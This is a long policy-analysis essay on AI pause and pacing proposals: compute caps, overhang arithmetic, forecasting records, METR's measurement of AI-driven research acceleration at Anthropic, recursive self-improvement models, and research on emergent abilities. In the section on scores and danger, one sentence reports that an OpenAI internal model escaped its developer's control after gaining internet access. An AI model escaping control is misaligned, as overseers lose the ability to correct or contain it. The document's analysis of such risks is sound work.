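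The draft's introduction cites two forecasts. Amodei had told the US Senate that AI that could enable biological weapons was likely within two to three years, and Yoshua Bengio had said that people could lose control of AI in as little as a few years. Both forecasts support acting soon, but neither is about FLOP, and the draft doesn't explain why it sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²³ or 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap, so the treaty would have banned a model that the public was already using.

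If the cap takes effect and nobody lowers it, while research makes algorithms *r* times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap matches GPT-4 after ln(20)/ln(*r*) years. To prevent this, the parties would have to divide the cap by *r* every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a run at the cap matches GPT-4 | Cap after one year, to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 3.3×10²³ FLOP |
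| 6 times | 1.7 years | 1.7×10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 6.3×10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.7×10²² FLOP |

This calculation starts from the algorithms behind GPT-4 and relies on the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. It assumes that better algorithms can fully replace compute, though some methods may help only in large runs. It also assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate when they can no longer test them at full scale. If either assumption fails, the cap lasts longer. But the calculation also ignores the extra compute that companies spend when a model answers a question, which would make a capped model more useful.

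Miotti's draft allows for this problem by having states meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and it acknowledges that the thresholds will need to fall. If research makes training 3 times more efficient each year, annual meetings are frequent enough, because a training run at the cap would still be well short of GPT-4 when the parties meet. At 16 times, a year of research would close most of the gap, and at 60 times, a run at the cap would overtake GPT-4 before the first meeting. Automatic reductions would be safer than reductions that need a vote, since a single reluctant state might delay the vote.

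If the cap falls by a factor of 3 each year, it takes 6.3 years to drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to the draft's other threshold of 10²¹. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, it takes only 2.5 years. Inspectors would then have to find training runs a thousand times smaller than at the start. The same arithmetic applies if the cap is adopted late. By November 2026, after 3.7 years of algorithmic gains at a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of almost 6×10²⁵ FLOP using the algorithms of March 2023, or nearly three times GPT-4's training compute.

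Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, describe how such a cap would be enforced. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines chips with built-in limits, a global register of chips, and controls on exports and production. They cite a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, who wrote the scenario AI 2027, that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028. The forecast gives a deadline for building these controls but doesn't specify the level of the cap. For the level, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention figures common in regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at that limit would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. Inspectors could hardly intervene manually in that time, so the chips themselves would have to enforce the limits.

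Al Ramiah and colleagues choose compute over tests of dangerous capabilities because tests can't cover unknown ways of failing, which may be "fundamentally unpredictable". This is close to irreducible surprise, and if we can't predict how AI will fail, it's hard to see why we should trust a forecast of 2027–2028. They could answer that the date is only the earliest plausible one, which is enough to justify starting work on the machinery now.

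To keep the ceiling up to date, they suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. But by then somebody has already trained the more efficient model, and others may be using the same method. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and that margin would also have to cover this delay.

### The overhang objection

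Opponents often argue that, because of overhang, a pause would buy little time. One can write the objection as a formula:

net delay = pause length × (1 − share recovered by catch-up)

A six-month pause delays dangerous AI by three months if developers recover half of the lost progress soon afterward, and not at all if they recover all of it.

The growth rates above give a rough idea of the share. Suppose capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which normally grow by factors of 4.5 and 3 a year. A one-year pause that stops only large training runs leaves both growing. When it ends, developers have the chips and methods they would have had anyway, so they could recover nearly everything. The real share would be somewhat lower, since companies might buy fewer chips and would miss what they could learn only from large runs.

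If the pause also stops the stock of training chips from growing, only the improvement in algorithms carries over. On a logarithmic scale, that is ln(3)/ln(13.5), or 42%, of the year's progress, so the delay is about seven months. But if algorithms improve 16-fold a year instead of threefold, the share is 65% and the delay is just over four months. To get the full twelve months, the pause would have to stop research too. Restricting both chips and research is therefore a good reply to the objection, but how much of the delay comes from each depends on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which nobody knows well.

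A one-year pause that causes no net delay could still be useful if researchers used the year to make existing models safer. But if the horizon doubles every four months, recovering the full year would mean eightfold growth soon after the pause ends, which is risky because developers would have tested their safeguards on much weaker models. The measured trend would also be of little help, since capability would jump above it.

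### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments he had found reasonably compelling, which held that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes that month. At the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt gives for 2025, reaching eight hours would take about eight more months.

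AI 2027 looked wrong at the same time. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the user tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the fastest AI 2027 curve required four hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against it. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. If so, the curve was only a few months too early, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

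Cotra, who works at METR, erred in the other direction. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from February, it would reach 68 hours in December, having passed her central forecast of 24 hours about six months earlier.

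All of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead. If careful forecasters miss by up to eight months over such a short period, a pause that starts on a fixed date needs a margin of at least that much, and one based on a longer forecast needs more. A pause that starts when a measured level is reached doesn't require predicting the date, but governments still need a forecast to know when to have the systems for carrying it out ready.

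Extrapolation is difficult mainly because slopes change. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is 1.9 times since October 2025 on the company's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone would also fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A one-off jump would make every forecast date earlier by the same number of months, whereas a slope 1.9 times as steep would bring almost four years of progress at the old rate every two years.

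Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, the report led many forecasters to change their predictions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

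Others expect the curve to flatten. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is based on how companies scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its successes. Companies used little compute for it at first, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total compute, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total. The argument is sensible, but METR's November update still found exponential growth on some capabilities. If the slowdown comes in 2027 and the doubling time returns to 196 days, a two-month horizon could still arrive before 2029.

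### From a score to a danger

Even a perfect forecast of a score would not show when AI becomes dangerous, because nobody has established the level at which danger starts on any of these series. The evidence on how well scores predict performance on real work is also mixed.

Naam compared the benchmark trend with what AI companies report about their own research. After his adjustments for faulty tasks and tools, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons estimated from capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

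Naam makes a strong case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research today. His claim about growth depends more on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through the March figures suggests that agents then succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of about one hour. By October, they had that success rate on tasks of about three hours, which implies that the task length doubled every four to five months, close to the benchmark trend. The comparison is imperfect because researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but it suggests that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. If the benchmark and real-world horizons do grow at the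 same rate, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each.

Performance also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If dangerous AI needs good judgement about what to research, time horizons on checkable tasks will cross any threshold before AI has that judgement. If an AI can do great harm through hacking alone, these horizons may be a fair guide, because a program can often check whether a break-in worked.

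A score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features, and 62.7% with a neutral one. A trigger set at 80% would have been met only with the first harness. The higher score is probably the better one to use for safety purposes, since people who misuse a model will also use the best software they can get. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that even a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

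Some people reject any inference from scores to danger. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect its effects to arrive slowly, as companies and institutions adapt to it. Kapoor welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who share this view prefer market indicators to capability curves.

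On this view, a rising horizon gives no reason to pause, because society would have years to notice and respond to harm. That is plausible for dangers that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses, but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control before release, as OpenAI's internal model did when it gained internet access in September 2026. Investors can't price in what a company hasn't disclosed, so a trigger based on revenue or adoption would fire too late for such dangers.

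## Models of AI research feedback: the case for limiting how fast AI builds AI

Extrapolating a capability curve means assuming that whatever has driven it so far will continue much as before. Until recently the main drivers were chips, researchers and better algorithms. Once AI systems do a good share of the research themselves, their capability starts to affect the rate of progress, and past rates become a poor guide. This feedback, called recursive self-improvement, underlies several proposals from 2026 that would limit how fast AI builds AI, even before there is any sign of harm.

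### From Good's argument to a condition

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task. It could design a better machine, which would be an even better designer, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine may be better than the last, but the improvements could get smaller or take longer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when they would speed up instead. (Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR.)

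They begin with a standard economic model of innovation. Call algorithmic efficiency *A* and research effort *R*. Leaving out a constant, the model is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows. Economists usually find this pattern. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

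Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and doubling *A* doubles *R* because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, meaning the number of doublings in efficiency that one doubling of effort eventually produces. If it is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table uses invented numbers, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

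| Return to research | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Real capability cannot become infinite, so the model must become inaccurate at some point because something it leaves out runs short.

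AI systems do only part of the research today, so the full condition has three factors: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If their product is above one, the result is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if a company adds no staff or chips.

None of this requires a jump in capabilities. Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of the loop in 2023, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Progress is smooth but becomes very fast, so this kind of sudden gain is easier to prepare for than an unexplained leap, provided somebody is measuring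 the rate of progress.

### What could stop the loop

AI research may go only as fast as the people who still do part of the work. METR's Thomas Kwa applies this idea to programming in a LessWrong post, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If an engineer spends half their time on work other than coding, and that time can't be reduced, then even instant coding only doubles their output. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to. By this reasoning, either non-coding work took up less than an eighth of their time, which is hard to believe, or AI has sped up that work too, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old. Human review is a bottleneck of this kind, and a company could deliberately keep it to slow development.

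Experiments may be a tighter limit, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The limit is much looser if clever researchers can learn the same things from smaller experiments. Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive, so it's hard to predict whether the loop will take off.

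A feedback loop can also start and then stall. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some algorithms also have natural limits, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Such a stalled loop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt and consider likely, would at first look much like an explosion.

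Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop is slower than the one in which AI does AI research, but it loosens the limits on compute, and a rule on AI's role in research wouldn't restrict it.

Finally, the loop might accelerate only a narrow set of abilities. It needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, a task where a computer can often check the result. AI could improve quickly at this and other checkable tasks, such as mathematics and coding, but slowly at work where success is harder to judge. This possibility makes automated research a less reliable sign that AI is about to surpass people at everything, though a narrow acceleration would still be worrying if it included hacking.

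### Estimates of the loop's strength

One can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, either for frontier systems as a whole or for their main training stage. If salaries make up a third of research costs, headcount grows 2.5-fold a year and compute grows 3.3-fold, then effort grows about threefold a year. All three assumptions fit the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The return is then about 0.8 with 2.5-fold algorithmic progress, almost exactly one with threefold progress, and 2.1 with tenfold progress.

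Published estimates of the return range from slightly below the threshold of one to about two, so they don't settle whether fully automated research would accelerate, even before allowing for bottlenecks. Better data would help a lot. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budget goes to running AI researchers.

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration in today's partly automated research becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so if the index rises 15 points a year, research productivity would have to grow eightfold each year to reach the threshold, while 9% per point gives less than fourfold growth.

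The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which people tend to judge badly. If they exaggerate the speedup, the feedback loop is even weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's report of November 2026 is the closest outsiders have come to directly measuring the AI research feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

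METR's staff judged that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it was really 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their judgement drew on a benchmark estimate of 1.9, which varied between 1.1 and 2.9 when they changed the analysis and fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers. They suggested that the 1.4 figure may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

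METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. But METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Either could make the estimate of a 1.9-fold total speed-up too high.

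Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing. The two figures also measure different things. If AI makes people 12 times faster at some of their tasks but the company advances only twice as fast, something else is limiting its progress, probably experiments or human work.

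METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair point, but if such evidence stays secret, a trigger based on it would require the public to trust the few people with access.

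METR's doubling is compatible with the finding that the loop is only three-fifths as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. That threshold assumes that staff and chips stop growing, and at Anthropic they haven't. In the economists' model, if those inputs keep growing, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.6, that factor is 2.5, which is more than enough for a doubling. It reaches 5 at *s* = 0.8 and 10 at *s* = 0.9, so a company whose loop strengthens gradually would see its progress speed up a great deal before it crossed the threshold.

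This distinction affects what a pause must cover. Below the threshold, a company whose chips and staff stop growing will gradually slow down, but above it the company keeps accelerating on the chips it already has. In that case, a pause would have to restrict how companies use AI in research as well as freeze the supply of chips.

### A trigger on research instead of harm

The feedback argument is a reason to act when AI takes over AI research, even if no model has yet shown a dangerous ability. In the example with a return of 2, 41 months remain at the start, about 20 after two doublings and about 10 after four. Regulators who wait for evidence of harm may lose most of their time to respond. A rule triggered by AI's role in research also doesn't require anyone to know how capable AI must be to become dangerous.

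Limiting how fast AI builds AI requires a reliable way to measure automation, and the dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how difficult that is. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

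METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read Anthropic's safety policy as setting a threshold at "dramatic acceleration" and thought the company had already passed it.

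The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. A legal trigger at a twofold speed-up would leave a company and its regulator arguing over statistics while the feedback loop continued. Anthropic has probably also passed a more cautious trigger of 1.5, since that is the lower end of METR's confidence interval. A trigger that has clearly not fired yet would have to be set near 3 or use another measure, such as the first model that contributes to its successor with no human help.

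Experts also underestimated how quickly the feedback loop would strengthen. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A regulator who relied on that forecast would have expected to have much more time to prepare.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* avoids much of this difficulty because its signatories asked for pacing tools without claiming to know how large the acceleration would be. A real risk of acceleration is enough to justify building the tools, but a government would need an estimate of the feedback loop's strength to decide when to use them and how much to slow development.

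### Amodei's two essays and the waiting period

Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 relies on a firmer forecast. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. METR's later report supports the role of AI but dates the faster growth from October 2025 and suspects that other factors contributed at first. (Amodei also cited a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which is a different kind of evidence.)

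His first step, placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, fits this mechanism well. AI research happens in private, on models the public may never see, so a limit on it would be almost impossible to enforce from outside.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

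Amodei proposes the speed limit as a way to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI to build AI. AI companies have long used models for mundane jobs such as filtering data, and hardly anyone wants to ban that. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it. He suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before developers could use a new and significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

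Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. It can use the model for safety research immediately, which seems sensible because the purpose of slowing down is to let safety catch up. But some research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow long instructions more reliably makes it safer and also better at research. Anthropic alone decides how to classify such projects.

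The wait doesn't stop research, either. Until it ends, Anthropic's staff can keep working on the next model with the previous one.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Häggström calculates how much time a 14-day wait per generation of Claude would add. He assumes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. He also assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits and that no overhang builds up, and he thinks both of these assumptions are generous to Amodei. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. He thinks six generations may be far too many.

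On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against the wait Anthropic has adopted than against the longer one Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström also criticizes Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do the same. He argues that a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

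The assumption that research stops is wrong, and correcting it weakens Amodei's case. Suppose research is *k* times as fast with a new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, researchers using the old model do work that would take *w*/*k* days with the new one, so they lose only *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days. Over six generations, this gives the following delays in days.

| Wait per generation | Research stops | New model doubles research speed | New model raises it by half |
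|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 | 42 | 28 |
| 60 days | 360 | 180 | 120 |
| 90 days | 540 | 270 | 180 |

The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model gives similar or smaller numbers. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on favourable assumptions, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A law that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities would cause less delay, because a developer could advance in steps too small to count.

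Responding to the complaint that the waits are short, Amodei said that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may add days over time, The Straits Times reported. This argument is better than the arithmetic suggests, because without a wait the time between generations could in principle shrink to weeks and then to days. If each model must be held for the full period before it can contribute to the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. A fixed wait therefore matters most during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need the time.

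The limit's effect depends on how fast companies already train new models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. A 14-day wait is well below that interval and would limit the loop only if the loop became several times faster. A 60-day wait is longer than the interval, so researchers would always work with a model at least one generation old. But the rule caps the number of turns, not how much capability each one adds. If a single generation could add a very large gain, even four turns a year might be too many.

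The proposed wait is also short compared with what Amodei says he needs. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" before critical capability levels, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, each month of delay in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work requires a wait of 17 or 18 days per model. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining a year would require about seven months per model, and gaining two years about fourteen. Amodei's other principles might provide some of the remaining time, and the agency could extend the wait, but 60 to 90 days doesn't follow from his estimate of the time required, and 14 days is far less than it implies.

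Others object that the plan would allow too much acceleration. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Lifland finds waiting periods promising but wants longer ones, and he sees even the 14-day version as useful practice.

However, he would rather limit the compute that companies may spend on AI research than block models that reach a capability level without matching safety improvements. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a particular model may become, so case-by-case approval could end up endorsing companies that continue to act dangerously. A compute cap doesn't require that judgement or depend on which models count as new. It also limits two of the main inputs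 to the loop, the experiments and the AIs doing the research.

But a fixed cap may not be enough. If the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining, progress will speed up even without additional compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, just as limits on training runs must fall when algorithms improve, and they would need to know how strong the loop is to decide how fast to lower it.

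## Experiments on abrupt capability gains

Capability could also rise suddenly without a feedback loop if larger models have "emergent capabilities" that smaller ones lack, as the 2023 open letter warned. Researchers can test this by training and comparing models of many sizes, so they have studied it in experiments far more than recursive self-improvement.

### What researchers found in 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls very regularly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that individual skills can improve much less regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy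 was 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion. They compared this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. They warned that harmful abilities might also appear abruptly.

The jump from 8% to 80% may have been less abrupt than it looks, because the larger model was 13 times the size of the smaller one and OpenAI had trained no models of intermediate size.

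Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The same ability could appear at quite different scales in different models. Simple arithmetic emerged at about 2×10²² FLOP of training compute in GPT-3 but at 10²³ in Google's LaMDA, so a compute threshold would not reliably predict even this skill.

The most worrying example for forecasters in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the training compute. If experts make the same mistake about a dangerous ability, they may think it needs a scientific breakthrough when it only needs a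 larger training run.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers score the answers. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

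Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. The error rate per step halves in each row below.

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 36% |
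| 2.5% | 0.975 | 60% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 1.2% has a 31% chance of failing all of 100 attempts, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

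This explains the jump without requiring a sudden change inside the model. But anyone who watches only the final score will still be surprised, because the scores of zero and about 1% in the first two rows of the table give little reason to expect 36% two rows later. Someone who had counted errors per step would have seen them halve and could have predicted the jump.

All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable for measuring dangerous capabilities. A hacker who gets the first 19 steps of a 20-step attack right but fails the last may achieve nothing, so the harm arrives as abruptly as the final score rises. Evaluators therefore need the final score to measure the danger and the step score to anticipate it.

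The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than *p*²⁰, while one very hard step can block a task no matter how good the model is at the rest. Scoring the steps also requires knowing what they are, which is difficult for an attack nobody has worked out yet.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

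*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the check on two large multiple-choice exams, replacing right-or-wrong marking with continuous scores, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Scores still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together during training. The scoring argument therefore explains many jumps but not all.

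A fixed loss threshold would help forecasters because they can predict loss well, but they learn where the threshold lies only after some model has crossed it.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of different seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had trained on and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, even where the typical result jumped.

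Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, randomly reset part of the last layers of each, and trained them again on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher. The split persisted under a continuous score. The skill was modest, mostly answering in the right format, and nobody has trained 80 copies of a frontier model to see whether the pattern holds there.

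If it does hold, testing one small model gives little evidence about a larger one. Suppose a dangerous skill appears in 10% of training runs at some size. A developer who trains one model of that size has a 90% chance of missing it, and one who trains ten still has a 35% chance.

### Predicting a skill before training

To predict what a large model will be able to do before paying to train it, developers usually train small models, find how their test scores depend on loss, and extend the curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped.

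Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used existing data from two projects and expect that better methods may solve some of these problems. Schaeffer had argued that emergence was largely a mirage, but in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), he and his co-authors accept that specific capabilities are much harder to predict than loss.

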